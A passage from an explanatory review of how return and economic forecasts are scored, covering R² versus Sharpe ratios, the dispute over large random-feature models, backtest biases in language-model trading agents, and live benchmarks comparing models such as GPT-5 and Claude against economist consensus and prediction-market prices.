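Finance researchers usually report squared error as R², the earlier skill formula applied to squared errors, often with the average past return as the benchmark. R² is zero for forecasts as accurate as the benchmark and negative for less accurate ones. *Is sophistication a panacea?* (2026) notes that R² rarely exceeds 5% for forecasts of returns, so these forecasts can seem nearly useless.

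In 2008, John Campbell and Samuel Thompson showed why such a small number can matter. Consider an investor who holds more of an asset when its expected return is higher and less when its risk is higher. Let S be the asset's Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above the safe interest rate divided by the volatility of that return. Let γ measure how much the investor dislikes risk. Her average return above the safe rate is

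- S²/γ without a forecast
- (S² + R²) / (γ(1 − R²)) with one

The forecast therefore raises her return by a fraction of roughly R²/S², and over a short period S² is also tiny. The US stock market had an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.51 between 1931 and 2020, according to *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The monthly ratio is about 0.15, so S² is about 0.022. A monthly forecast with an R² of 0.5% would raise the investor's average return by 24%, and one with an R² of 5% would make it three and a half times as large. An R² of 0.5% corresponds to a hit rate of only about 52%, by the earlier formula linking correlation to hit rate.

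These gains assume that the forecasts are the right size, that trading is free and that the investor can borrow without limit. If every forecast were three times too large, R² measured against a forecast of zero would fall from 0.5% to −1.5%, but the hit rate would not change.

### The dispute over the "virtue of complexity"

A forecast can therefore contain a useful signal and still have a negative R². Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2022), in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, rely on this point in defending very large models. They forecast the US stock market's monthly return from 15 standard predictors, such as interest rates, inflation and the previous month's return. Their largest model worked as follows:

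1. Add up the 15 predictors using random weights, and take the sine or cosine of the total.
2. Repeat with new random weights until there are 12,000 such features.
3. Fit a combination of the features to the last twelve months of returns, with a penalty on large coefficients.
4. Forecast the next month's return, and use the forecast as the size of the position.

Kelly and colleagues fitted models with thousands of coefficients to twelve observations, a practice textbooks warn against. They proved that, under their assumptions, expected performance keeps improving as such a model grows, and they recommend the largest model an analyst can compute. R² was well below zero for most of their models, but their slides on the work, *The Virtue of Complexity* (2022), report a Sharpe ratio of about 0.4 a year for the largest one. Kelly and colleagues attribute this mostly to good timing, not to the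 market's general rise. The strategy almost never bet on a fall, and it cut its position to nearly zero before 14 of 15 recessions.

Kelly and colleagues conclude that R² is the wrong test of a model's economic benefit because it penalizes errors of scale. They cite Leitch and Tanner in support.

Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, accepts that the strategy did well on historical data but disputes that this success came from learning. When there are far more features than months, the forecast becomes a weighted average of the last twelve returns. Each month's weight depends on how closely its predictors resemble the current ones. Most predictors change slowly, so the most recent months get the most weight. The result is a momentum strategy, which bets that recent gains will continue. When the predictors are volatile, past months resemble the present less,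 so all the weights shrink and the position gets smaller. This would explain why the strategy retreated before recessions, even if the model could not foresee them.

Nagel tested the explanation by altering the historical returns so that losses tended to follow gains. A model that learned from its data should have started trading on reversals, but this one kept trading on momentum, and its returns turned negative after adjusting for market exposure. Nagel also altered the predictors to remove most of their information about returns while preserving how slowly they changed and how volatile they were, and the strategy did nearly as well as before.

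Nagel summarizes several other critiques. Berk objected that the published Sharpe ratios were averages over 1,000 random draws of the features, so no investor could have achieved them. Buncic averaged the forecasts from different draws before measuring performance and found that larger models no longer did better. Fallahgoul derived limits on learning which imply that twelve months are too few to discover complex relationships. Kelly and Malamud replied to Buncic that an average of many simple models is in effect a complex model. In *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity* (2025), they maintain more generally that the challenges have "little bearing" on the original theory or findings.

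Guo and colleagues (2026) extended the criticism by adding an intercept, so that the model could predict the average return if the predictors contained no information. They compared the model with a trader who sets her position using only the average return of the last twelve months. The table gives annual Sharpe ratios.

| | 1931–1974 | 1975–2020 | 1931–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the market | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
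| Average of the last 12 months | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| 12,000 features, Kelly and colleagues' preferred penalty | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 12,000 features, no penalty | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.45 |

The large models performed about as well as the twelve-month average, and any extra return was not statistically significant. After 1975, all of these timing strategies did worse than holding the market. When Guo and colleagues chose the penalty using only data available at the time, they ended up with the largest possible option in 48% of months, which makes the model's forecast almost identical to the average. In another test, they replaced the real predictors with randomly chosen stretches of data from other dates. About two thirds of these meaningless replacements produced a higher Sharpe ratio than the real predictors.

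The critics have the stronger case about what the model learned from twelve months of data, but Kelly and colleagues are right that R² can miss a useful signal whose scale is wrong. A complicated model can earn a respectable Sharpe ratio by effectively following a simple rule. A backtest should therefore include that rule as a benchmark, just as a test of hit rate should include always predicting "up".

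### Profiting with a model less accurate than the market

A trader can make money without being more accurate than the market price. Hubáček and Šír (2020), in *Beating the market with a bad predictive model*, describe an advantage traders have over market makers, the firms that quote prices to everyone else. A market maker loses if its price is wrong in either direction, while a trader only has to judge correctly whether the true value is above or below that price. If a share is worth 100 and the price is 98, a trader who values it at 110 buys it and gains 2, although her estimate is off by 10 and the price is off by only 2.

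Over many trades, the result depends on how closely her errors follow the market's. Let σₘ be the typical size of the market's error, σₜ the typical size of the trader's, and ρ the correlation between the two. If neither is biased, and she buys or sells one unit for every unit of difference between her estimate and the price, her average profit is

σₘ² − ρσₘσₜ

Suppose the market's typical error, σₘ, is 1 and a trader's, σₜ, is 2. If the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.3, she gains 0.4 per trade on average, and if ρ is 0.7, she loses 0.4. She profits whenever ρ is below σₘ/σₜ, which is one half here.

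The trader profits when ρ is below one half, and under the same condition, mixing a little of her estimate into the price gives a more accurate forecast than the price alone. When the errors are unrelated, the best mixture is 80% price and 20% estimate, which cuts the squared error from 1 to 0.8. A developer who only compared the trader's squared error of 4 with the market's 1 would reject her model. Squared error can still identify a valuable model of this kind if the evaluator scores how much it adds to the benchmark, not just how accurate it is alone.

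Hubáček and Šír propose training models so that their errors correlate less with the market's, because they think training for accuracy alone often lowers profits. Their calculations mostly leave out the gap between buying and selling prices, which a real trader's gains would have to exceed. Low correlation may be hard to achieve with a language model, because its training data includes much of the same news and analysis used by the people who set the price.

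### Why positions need calibrated sizes

Like a hit rate, the Sharpe ratio doesn't depend on overall scale, because doubling every position doubles both the average return and its volatility. But scale matters to someone trading real money. When the trader from earlier holds x units and the price moves by y, her payoff after a deduction for risk is xy − x²/2. If calibrated forecasts earn her an average of G, forecasts that are k times too large earn her (2k − k²)G. Forecasts twice the right size therefore wipe out her gain, and forecasts three times the right size lose her 3G.

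Trading costs also make size important. If a trade costs 0.1% and the true expected move is 0.05%, she should stay out. A model that gets the direction right but predicts a move of 0.3% will lead her to trade and lose 0.05% on average. Limits on position size cause a different problem. If a fund may hold at most one unit, and a model overstates moves so much that every forecast pushes the fund to that limit, the fund will hold as much on a weak signal as on a strong one. It will then be using only the direction of the forecasts.

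*Utility-Weighted Forecasting and Calibration for Risk-Adjusted Decisions under Trading Frictions* (Wright, 2026) tested whether better calibration helps under such conditions. A fixed rule turned each forecast, a full probability distribution, into a position after allowing for costs and limits on borrowing and trading. Wright then recalibrated the distributions, giving most weight to errors that would change the position in a costly way. An error matters more, for example, when the trader is already close to a limit. A score that emphasizes extreme outcomes can't account for this, because its weights depend only on the outcome.

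Wright ran the test on stock-index futures, with an analysis plan fixed in advance. He chose the settings on earlier data and measured performance only on later data. Recalibrating the forecasts reduced the decision loss, a measure of how badly the positions turned out after costs, by over 30%. Positions ran into a limit 5.1% of the time, down from 16.0%. This fits Wright's explanation that overconfident forecasts lead to oversized positions and excessive trading.

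During a period of falling portfolio values, recalibration with the special weighting improved the Sharpe ratio from −3.62 to −2.29. The forecasts lost money with and without it, so a trader who stayed out of the market would have done better. The baseline forecasts had no recalibration, so the comparison doesn't measure how much the special weighting adds to ordinary recalibration.

### What backtests of language models can hide

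Some early trading signals from language models had a direction but no size. In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (2023), Alejandro Lopez-Lira and Yuehua Tang asked ChatGPT whether news headlines were good or bad for a company's share price. They scored each answer as +1 for good, −1 for bad, or 0 if the model was unsure. The headlines were published after the model's training data ended, and the scores helped predict the next day's returns.

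*Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2026) notes that signals of this type are not complete trading strategies, because a trader must also decide how much to buy and when, and account for costs. The study concerns later systems, in which language-model agents read news and company filings and choose whether to buy, hold or sell. Developers had tested these agents on few stocks and over short periods. FinMem was tested on five stocks over six months, and TradingAgents on three stocks over three months.

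The choice of stocks can inflate such results. Survivorship bias arises when a backtest leaves out companies that later failed or left the stock exchange. Look-ahead bias arises when it uses information that nobody had at the time. Picking Tesla and Amazon for a test of past years involves both, because researchers already know these companies did well. Data-snooping bias comes from trying many strategies on the same data and reporting the best. If twenty worthless strategies each have an independent 5% chance of looking significant, there is a 64% chance that at least one will.

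Six months is also too short to measure a Sharpe ratio. The standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of years, which is 1.4 for six months and 0.22 for twenty years. FinMem reported a Sharpe ratio of 2.68 on Tesla shares between October 2022 and April 2023, which is less than two standard errors above zero. When Li and colleagues ran FinMem over the same dates, they got 0.93 with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and 0.40 with its larger GPT-4o.

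Li and colleagues then built a longer and broader backtest called FINSABER. It covers 2004 to 2024 and includes companies that later dropped out of the S&P 500 share index. The researchers select stocks by fixed rules, so they can't pick winners. The table compares FinMem and another agent, FinAgent, with buying and holding the same shares.

| | Buy and hold | FinMem | FinAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
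| Five random stocks at a time: Sharpe ratio | 0.32 | −0.25 | 0.09 |
| Five random stocks at a time: annual return | 6.7% | −0.1% | 4.5% |
| Stocks with strong recent gains: Sharpe ratio | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Stocks with strong recent gains: annual return | 9.9% | 3.6% | 14.0% |

FinAgent had the highest average return on stocks with strong recent gains, but its Sharpe ratio was much lower than that of buying and holding. Neither agent earned a statistically significant return beyond what its market exposure would explain.

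The researchers also found that the agents took too little risk in rising markets and too much in falling ones. In years when the S&P 500 rose by at least 20%, FinAgent's Sharpe ratio was 0.12, compared with 0.61 for buying and holding. In years when the index fell by at least 20%, FinAgent's ratio was −0.38, compared with −0.28 for buying and holding. A hit rate might not reveal this problem, because it does not depend on how much an agent held when the market moved.

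The language models had probably seen some of this market history in training. Li and colleagues argue that any such memory would have helped the agents, so it can't explain their poor results. But Eliseev and Seleznev found that telling a model to ignore later events does not work reliably, so memory could explain good results in another backtest. Li and colleagues tested only two agents, both with models from the GPT-4o generation, so their results are weak evidence of how the best models of late 2026 would trade. Newer models are also harder to backtest because their training data runs closer to the present, which leaves less market history they haven't seen.

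## Live tests on economic data releases

A live test avoids the memory problem by collecting each forecast before the outcome exists. Zhao and colleagues built LiveMacroEval, a live test on US economic data, and scored the same forecasts on size, direction and simulated betting profits.

### How LiveMacroEval collects forecasts

The test covers sixteen indicators of output, spending, prices, jobs and housing. Every hour, the researchers asked four models with web search (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-80B) for new forecasts. The forecasts for each indicator start in the last week of the month it covers and stop when the official figure comes out. The main results run from November 2025 to March 2026 and include at most 77 releases per model, five for each of fifteen monthly indicators and two for quarterly growth.

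The main benchmark is the Bloomberg consensus, the median forecast of a panel of professional economists. The researchers also collected five forecasts from regional Federal Reserve banks and ran a statistical model that extrapolates each indicator from its past values.

The researchers found little sign that models with web search copied these benchmarks. The models' last forecasts typically differed from the consensus by 0.42 times the size of a normal surprise, and the gap didn't close as the release approached. GPT-5's largest revisions also did not cluster around the Federal Reserve banks' updates. Copying might have been possible, since the researchers took the consensus from a public website for a later round of the test. A model that copied the consensus exactly would have scored zero, which is better than most of the models' scores.

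### From a predicted surprise to a predicted market move

Zhao and colleagues wanted one number that covers all sixteen indicators, so they convert every forecast into a predicted move in share prices. For the main score, called the LiveMacro Score, they do the following:

1. Subtract the consensus from the model's last forecast before the release, and divide by the typical size of that indicator's past surprises. This is the model's predicted surprise.
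2. Multiply it by the indicator's sensitivity, which is how far share prices have moved in the past for a surprise of typical size.
3. Add up the results for indicators released at the same moment. This is the predicted market move.
4. Compare it with the actual move in S&P 500 futures, contracts that track the US share index, from five minutes before the release to 30 minutes after.

The researchers estimated the sensitivities from 2,163 release times between January 2010 and October 2025 and fixed them before scoring any live forecasts. Share prices fall by about 0.11% when annual consumer price inflation is higher than expected by a typical amount. They rise by 0.10% after a typical positive surprise in the main survey of manufacturers, and by 0.005% after one in existing home sales.

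The consensus always predicts a surprise of zero, and so a market move of zero. If y is the actual move at each release and x is the model's predicted move, the score is

(Σy² − Σ(y − x)²) / (Σy² + Σ(y − x)²)

A model that predicts every market move perfectly scores 1, one that matches the consensus scores 0, and a very bad one approaches −1.

The directional version keeps only the signs of the same predicted moves. It is the size-weighted hit rate described earlier, with each release counting in proportion to how far the market moved.

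### Inflation in March 2026

Annual inflation rose from 2.4% in February 2026 to 3.3% in March, after a surge in gasoline prices. Economists had expected 3.4%, according to the Econoday survey listed by CME Group and the Bloomberg consensus reported by the news site Parameter. The surprise was −0.1 percentage points.

Wallstreetcn's *U.S. March CPI at 3.3% Year-on-Year* (2026) reported that S&P 500 futures were up 0.19% soon after the release. The last two columns of the table are only illustrative because they are based on the assumptions that this rise was the market's reaction and that a typical inflation surprise is 0.1 points.

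| | Last forecast | Predicted surprise | Predicted market move | Score on this release alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.30% | −0.10 | +0.11% | +0.71 |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.20% | −0.20 | +0.22% | +0.94 |
| Consensus | 3.40% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.42% | +0.02 | −0.02% | −0.11 |
| Qwen3-80B | 2.70% | −0.70 | +0.79% | −0.82 |

All four models correctly predicted that inflation would rise from February. Claude was wrong about whether it would come in above or below the consensus forecast, though its own forecast was only 0.12 points too high. Qwen3-80B got that direction right but predicted a gap from the consensus seven times too large. Qwen3-80B therefore ranks above Claude on direction relative to the consensus, but far below it on any error measure.

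Qwen3-80B predicted the direction correctly, but for a bad reason. Its forecasts stayed close to 2.65% all week, near the inflation rate excluding food and energy, and did not account for the jump in gasoline prices at all. If economists had expected 3.2%, the same forecast would have been scored as wrong on direction.

GPT-5's forecast matched the official figure exactly, but in this illustration it scores lower than Qwen3-235B because the market rose by more than a surprise of −0.1 points would normally cause. Inflation excluding food and energy, which isn't one of the sixteen indicators, also came in 0.1 points below expectations and may have caused the extra rise.

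The exact match also depended partly on timing, because the score counts only the last forecast before the release on April 10. GPT-5's hourly forecasts varied widely, with a median of 2.5% between April 2 and April 7. They rose towards 3% on April 8, when a government report showed an unexpectedly large fall in gasoline stocks and the Federal Reserve published minutes warning of higher inflation.

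### One formula for size and direction

The earlier formula for squared error relative to the consensus also applies here, with the size κ and the alignment φ now describing market moves instead of surprises. It comes from expanding the square:

Σ(y − x)² / Σy² = 1 − 2Σxy/Σy² + Σx²/Σy² = 1 − 2κφ + κ²

because κφ equals Σxy/Σy². If we call this ratio R, dividing the top and bottom of the LiveMacro Score by Σy² gives

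score = (1 − R) / (1 + R) = (2κφ − κ²) / (2 + κ² − 2κφ)

As before, the forecaster beats the consensus, and so gets a positive score, only when κ is smaller than 2φ. R equals (κ − φ)² + 1 − φ², so for a positive φ the best size is κ = φ, where R is lowest and the score is φ²/(2 − φ²). If φ is zero or negative, the forecaster can do no better than repeat the consensus.

The table shows results for a forecaster with an alignment of 0.25, or a hit rate of about 58% if everything follows a bell curve.

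| Size κ | Error relative to consensus, R | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.96 | +0.020 |
| 0.25 | 0.94 | +0.032 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.50 | −0.20 |
| 3.00 | 8.50 | −0.79 |

Forecaster B from the six-release example had perfect alignment but a size of 3, so R is 4 and the score is −0.6. Forecaster A, who got every direction wrong but barely departed from the consensus, scores −0.06.

### Shrinking a forecast towards the consensus

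A forecaster whose predicted surprises are too large can fix them by moving every forecast part of the way back to the consensus:

new forecast = consensus + (φ/κ) × (old forecast − consensus)

Suppose the consensus for monthly inflation is 0.2% and a model with an alignment of 0.25 and a size of 1 forecasts 0.6%. It should report 0.3%. Shrinking the gap between each of its forecasts and the consensus by the same proportion raises its score from −0.20 to +0.032 without changing its hit rate.

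A forecaster has to estimate the right amount of shrinkage from past releases. With 77 releases, the standard error of φ is about 0.11, so a model with a true alignment of 0.25 could easily have an estimated alignment anywhere between 0.03 and 0.47. But shrinking too much usually does less harm than shrinking too little. If the model's directions are no better than chance, a size of 0.1 adds only 1% to the consensus's squared error, while a size of 1 doubles it.

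### How the models scored

The table shows the main results, along with the betting returns on two months of inflation data. The last column is explained below.

| | LiveMacro Score | Directional score | Betting return on inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +0.004 | 0.572 | −40% |
| Bloomberg consensus | 0 | no call | +44% |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.028 | 0.388 | +1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.029 | 0.430 | −72% |
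| Qwen3-80B | −0.122 | 0.567 | +11% |

GPT-5's score means its squared error was 0.8% lower than the consensus's, which is effectively a tie. Its inflation forecasts alone contributed +0.0088, so its forecasts for the other fifteen indicators together lowered its score. The result also depends on which hour's forecast counts. GPT-5 scored −0.010 when the researchers averaged over its last five forecasts before each release, and −0.017 when they used its median forecast from the day before.

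Qwen3-80B had the worst LiveMacro Score of the four models but nearly the best directional score. We can combine the two scores to estimate the size and alignment of its predicted moves. If predicted and actual moves both follow bell curves centered on zero, the directional score equals (1 + φ)/2, where φ is the alignment. Qwen3-80B's alignment would then be about 0.13 and its size about 0.68, which is five times too large. If its departures from the consensus had been a fifth as large, it would have scored about +0.009 and beaten GPT-5.

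The same calculation gives Claude an alignment of −0.14 and a size of only 0.14. This fits the researchers' view that Claude's respectable LiveMacro Score came from small predictions and not from skill at direction. Not all of its predictions were small, though. It forecast growth of 4.24% for the last quarter of 2025, when the consensus was 2.8% and the official figure was 1.4%.

These differences in directional scores could be luck. If all 77 moves had been the same size, random guessing would have produced a score with a standard error of 0.057. The real moves varied in size, so the standard error is larger. GPT-5 and Qwen3-80B are therefore only a little more than one standard error above 0.5. The statistical model, which doesn't read news, scored almost as well. The published confidence intervals reflect uncertainty about the market sensitivities, but not about which releases happened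 to fall in the test.

The models did best where economists were less accurate. GPT-5 scored +0.057 on output indicators, and Qwen3-235B scored +0.060 on housing. Consumer price inflation, retail sales and a second price index accounted for 87% of the average model's shortfall against the consensus. In four of the five months, the consensus missed inflation by 0.1 points or less. When actual surprises are that small, almost any departure from the consensus is too large.

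The models also made some of the same mistakes. Industrial production fell by 0.5% in March 2026, although economists had expected a rise of 0.1%. All four models forecast a larger rise, between 0.15% and 0.30%, so averaging them would not have helped.

### Betting on every hourly forecast

The third score uses prices from Polymarket, a prediction market where people can buy contracts on ranges of values, such as growth between 2.0% and 2.5%. Every hour, a simulated trader bets $1 on the range that contains the model's latest forecast. If the contract costs p dollars, the bet returns 1/p dollars if the official figure falls in that range and nothing if it doesn't. The score is the average profit per dollar:

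average of (1/p for a winning bet, 0 for a losing bet) − 1

A correct $1 bet at 11 cents returns about $9.09, while one at 99 cents returns about $1.01. The score therefore rewards being right before the market is, but doesn't depend on how far a wrong forecast missed.

For March inflation, the winning range was 2.8% or more. Qwen3-80B never forecast inflation that high and lost all 128 of its bets. GPT-5's last forecast was exactly right, but it lost $86.50 on its 128 bets because its forecasts repeatedly fell back to lower figures. The Cleveland Federal Reserve's forecast was in the right range every hour but made only $1.70, because by then market prices already implied that this range was nearly certain. Most of the Cleveland forecast's 92% return over the two months came from February, when bets on the right range were cheap.

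On economic growth, all four models made money, and three beat the Atlanta Federal Reserve's forecast. On unemployment, Claude did best, while the Bloomberg consensus and both Qwen models lost every bet.

The number of bets makes these results look more reliable than they are. GPT-5 placed 1,423 bets on growth in one month's window, but a single official figure decided all of them. The inflation and unemployment returns each depend on two figures. A model can therefore earn a huge return by repeating one lucky forecast every hour.

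### A team of agents that predicted smaller surprises

In July and August 2026, Zhao and colleagues tested two ways of improving Claude Sonnet 4.5. One was a plug-in for financial analysis, and the other was a team of three agents, all running on the same model. A researcher gathered evidence and made an estimate, a verifier independently recalculated each number, and a coordinator reconciled the two. The average surprise below is in units of each indicator's typical past surprise. The real surprises averaged 0.62.

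| | LiveMacro Score | Size κ | Alignment φ | Average predicted surprise | Surprises with the right sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | −0.080 | 0.34 | −0.08 | 0.97 | 38% |
| Financial plug-in | −0.055 | 0.31 | −0.03 | 0.80 | 31% |
| Team of agents | +0.020 | 0.10 | +0.25 | 0.26 | 54% |
| GPT-5 | −0.118 | – | – | 0.81 | 54% |

Only the team beat the consensus, and the formula separates the effect of its smaller predictions from that of its better alignment. If the plain prompt had kept its poor alignment but shrunk its predictions to the team's size, it would have scored −0.013. If it had kept its prediction size but had the team's alignment, it would have scored +0.028, which is better than the team's score. On this measure, the team gained more from better alignment than from smaller predictions. Its predictions were even too small, since their best size was 0.25.

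The researchers also scored the forecasts against the market move that the real surprises should have caused, instead of the actual move, to exclude other causes of market movement. The team scored +0.019 and the plain prompt −0.404. On this measure, neither change alone would have been enough, since the plain prompt would still have scored below −0.10 with only the size or only the alignment of the team's forecasts.

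GPT-5 got the sign right as often as the team but had the worst LiveMacro Score in the table. Zhao and colleagues point to the size of its predictions, but that is probably only part of the explanation. Under the formula, a model with positive alignment can score −0.118, as GPT-5 did, only if its size is above 0.52. The plain prompt had a size of 0.34, even though it predicted larger surprises on average than GPT-5. GPT-5's alignment was therefore probably negative. It seems to have been wrong on the releases where it predicted the largest market moves, which its 54% hit rate doesn't show because a hit rate counts every release equally.

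The team's predictions may be smaller because it reconciles two estimates. If the researcher's figure is 0.8 above the consensus and the verifier's is 0.2 below it, the midpoint is 0.3 above. The paper offers this explanation as a conjecture and doesn't test whether averaging two answers from the plain prompt would do as well. The team took about fifteen minutes per run and made an average of 173 web searches.

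The comparison covers about one month, in which most indicators came out once, so the gap between 54% and 38% may reflect only two or three predictions. When the researchers resampled the releases, the 95% interval for the team's advantage over the plain prompt on the LiveMacro Score ran from −0.093 to +0.209. On the version of the score that uses the real surprises, the interval excluded zero.

### Whether a developer needs both scores

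Zhao and colleagues' argument that a few large events can dominate squared errors also applies, to a lesser degree, to their directional score. Suppose the market moves by 1 on nine days and by 6 on a tenth. The tenth day accounts for 80% of the total squared movement, 40% of the total movement and 10% of the days. Weighting hits by the size of the move therefore reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. (The researchers did limit the influence of extreme events when they estimated the sensitivities, but the LiveMacro Score itself uses ordinary squared errors.)

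They also report a directional score because squared error can make timid forecasts look better than they are. Claude and Qwen3-235B both finished close to the consensus but had directional scores below 0.5, and a trader who bet on the direction of their predictions would have lost money. This is a good reason to look at direction separately. But timid forecasts partly deserve their better squared-error scores, because someone who uses the numbers as they stand is better off with a bad forecast that is timid than one that is bold.

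The directional score has the opposite weakness. It gives Qwen3-80B almost the same mark as GPT-5, so a user couldn't tell from it that Qwen3-80B's predicted surprises were several times too large. If κ and φ were published, the user could see both problems directly and know how much to shrink the forecasts. The researchers published them for the agent comparison but not for the main test.

### The stock market as a yardstick

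A model that knew every official figure in advance could still fall far short of a perfect LiveMacro Score, because share prices also move for other reasons. The published sizes from the July and August test imply that the market moves expected from the real surprises were slightly less than half as large as the actual moves. If the market had responded to surprises exactly as it did in the past, a perfect forecaster of the data would have scored only about 0.13. The team's +0.020 looks more impressive compared with 0.13 than with a perfect score, but so much unrelated price movement also makes small differences between models hard to measure.

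The ranking can also depend on what the predictions are judged against. In July and August, GPT-5 did worse than the plain prompt when judged by the market's actual moves (−0.118 versus −0.080) but better when judged by the real surprises (−0.267 versus −0.404).

Share-price weights also suit some users better than others. Inflation gets 33% of the weight, and the four most important indicators together get 79%. Unemployment gets 0.6%, and its estimated effect on share prices is too small to distinguish from zero. A central bank or a bond trader would probably care much more about unemployment. Zhao and colleagues defend keeping sensitivities fixed over time partly by noting that surprises in job growth moved US government bond yields by similar amounts in the 1990s and in the following two decades. But share prices may not respond to news in the same way as bond yields. When they left 2020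 out of the historical data, GPT-5's score stayed at +0.004 and Qwen3-235B's rose from −0.028 to −0.005.

### Two other live tests

Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026), in *ChatMacro*, asked GPT-4 Turbo for US inflation forecasts every hour from May 2024 to June 2025. For each month, they averaged the forecasts of that month's inflation made during the month and compared the average with the Cleveland Federal Reserve's forecast. GPT-4 Turbo's forecasts had a higher squared error, and the change from one month's forecast to the next had the wrong sign more often.

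The model did badly on both direction and size, so the two measures agreed in this case. The researchers also asked it to forecast past months back to 2019 and told it to ignore later information. It was still worse than the Cleveland Federal Reserve on both measures, but by much less, so the test on past data made it look better than it was. LiveMacroEval's directional measure compares each forecast with the consensus. Theirs compares it with the model's own previous forecast, so a model that was always two points too high could get a perfect directional score.

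*FinDeepForecast* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) ran a weekly test across eight economies for ten weeks from October 2025, with 296 scheduled economic figures and 128 yes-or-no questions about events such as interest-rate rises. The highest accuracy any system reached was 23.7% on the figures and 77.5% on the yes-or-no questions. The researchers conclude that precise numbers are intrinsically harder to forecast than events.

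The two percentages are not comparable, however. Someone who always gives the more common answer to a yes-or-no question will be right at least half the time, while a numerical forecast usually had to be within 1% of the official value to count as correct. For inflation of 3.3%, the margin is 0.033 percentage points, so Claude's forecast of 3.42% and Qwen3-80B's 2.70% would count as equally wrong.

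Web search improved predictions of figures much more than predictions of events. With search, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 1.0% to 19.6% on the figures, but only from 70.3% to 73.4% on the yes-or-no questions about events. A developer who looked only at the yes-or-no questions could easily have concluded that search barely helped.

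## Live tests in prediction markets and trading accounts

Prediction markets settle thousands of questions a year, so they produce results much faster than economic data releases do. Every question also has a market price, so a developer can compare a model's forecasts with the market and calculate what those forecasts would have earned.

### How a price serves as a probability

A "yes" contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. Suppose it costs 80 cents. A trader who puts the chance at 90% expects to make 10 cents by buying it, and one who puts it at 70% expects to make 10 cents by buying "no" for 20 cents. Their trades push the price towards a level at which neither side expects to profit from another trade. Evaluators therefore read a price of 80 cents as a probability of 80% and use it as the benchmark forecast.

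A contract's price is only an approximate probability. Polymarket and Kalshi, a US-regulated exchange, match offers from buyers and sellers, and the best available prices for "yes" and "no" usually add up to slightly more than $1. If those prices are 81 and 21 cents, an evaluator would divide 81 by 102 to get a 79% chance of "yes". Traders also pay fees. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) gives Kalshi's fee for accepting an existing offer as 7% × price × (1 − price), or 1.75 cents for a 50-cent contract. A trader who correctly estimates a 51% chance would lose money on average by buying at 50 cents, because the fee is larger than the expected gain of 1 cent.

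### Prophet Arena in 2025

Prophet Arena, a test by Yang and colleagues, covers 1,367 events that ended before October 11, 2025, about three quarters of them in sports. The events included 72,136 yes-or-no contracts. Every model received the same news summaries and market prices. The researchers left out forecasts made in the last three hours before an event ended, when access to breaking news matters more than reasoning.

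To measure return, they bet $1 per contract on the side with the higher ratio of forecast probability to price. The last column shows the amount returned per dollar, so 1 means breaking even.

| | Brier score | Calibration error | Return per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 0.042 | 0.943 |
| Grok-4 | 0.189 | 0.043 | 0.864 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 | 0.909 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 0.067 | 0.883 |
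| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 | 0.805 |
| Market price | 0.187 | 0.069 | 0.899 |

The five models rank differently in each column. Grok-4 came second on the Brier score but fourth on return. All five were better calibrated than the market, but only GPT-5 beat the market's Brier score, and its margin was well within the uncertainty. Even GPT-5, the top-ranked model, lost 5.7 cents per dollar, and the 95% interval for its return (0.901 to 0.985) is below the break-even value of 1.

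Long shots count heavily because every bet has the same stake, as in LiveMacroEval's betting test. In an example from the University of Chicago's *Breaking New Ground in Machine Learning and AI*, OpenAI's o3-mini gave Toronto FC a 30% chance of winning a match when the market price was 11%. Toronto won, and the bet returned nine times the stake, enough to cover eight losing bets. One match can't show whether 30% or 11% was the better forecast.

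Several leading models had better Brier scores than the market when they forecast long before an event ended, but the market overtook them closer to the end because traders absorbed new information faster. A model's profit therefore depends partly on when it trades.

### Splitting profit into accuracy and disagreement

Some models had beaten the market on proper scores and still lost money when someone bet on their forecasts. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, explain how this happens and propose a bet that avoids it. Their "proper" bet takes its size from a proper scoring rule. Let p be the forecast, q the market price, and G the convex curve behind the score, as before. The trader buys

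G′(p) − G′(q)

For the Brier score, the trader buys 2(p − q) "yes" contracts when the model's probability p is above the market's probability q, and 2(q − p) "no" contracts when it is below. The trader therefore buys more contracts when the model disagrees more with the market.

Each "yes" contract costs q and pays o, the outcome coded as 1 or 0. If trading itself costs nothing, the profit is

[G′(p) − G′(q)](o − q) = [S(p, o) − S(q, o)] + [G(q) − G(p) − (q − p)G′(p)]

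Substituting the earlier formula for a proper score, S(p, o) = G(p) + (o − p)G′(p), makes the terms in G(p) and G(q) cancel and leaves the left-hand side. The first bracket on the right is the score gap, meaning how much better the model scored than the market. The second is the divergence between forecast and price, which is never negative and equals (p − q)² for the Brier score. Averaging over outcomes and allowing for the effect of the trade on the price gives

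expected profit = score gap + divergence − cost of moving the price

In the third example, the forecast is 0.9, the price is 0.5 and the true probability is 0.6. The researchers score the probabilities of both "yes" and "no", which doubles the Brier scores used so far. The bet then amounts to 1.6 "yes" contracts at 50 cents each.

| | Event happens | Event does not happen | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
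| Score gap | +0.48 | −1.12 | −0.16 |
| Divergence | +0.32 | +0.32 | +0.32 |
| Profit | +0.80 | −0.80 | +0.16 |

The forecast is 30 points too high and the price is only 10 points too low, so the model's expected score is worse than the market's. The model still makes money on average, because each contract costs 50 cents and is worth 60.

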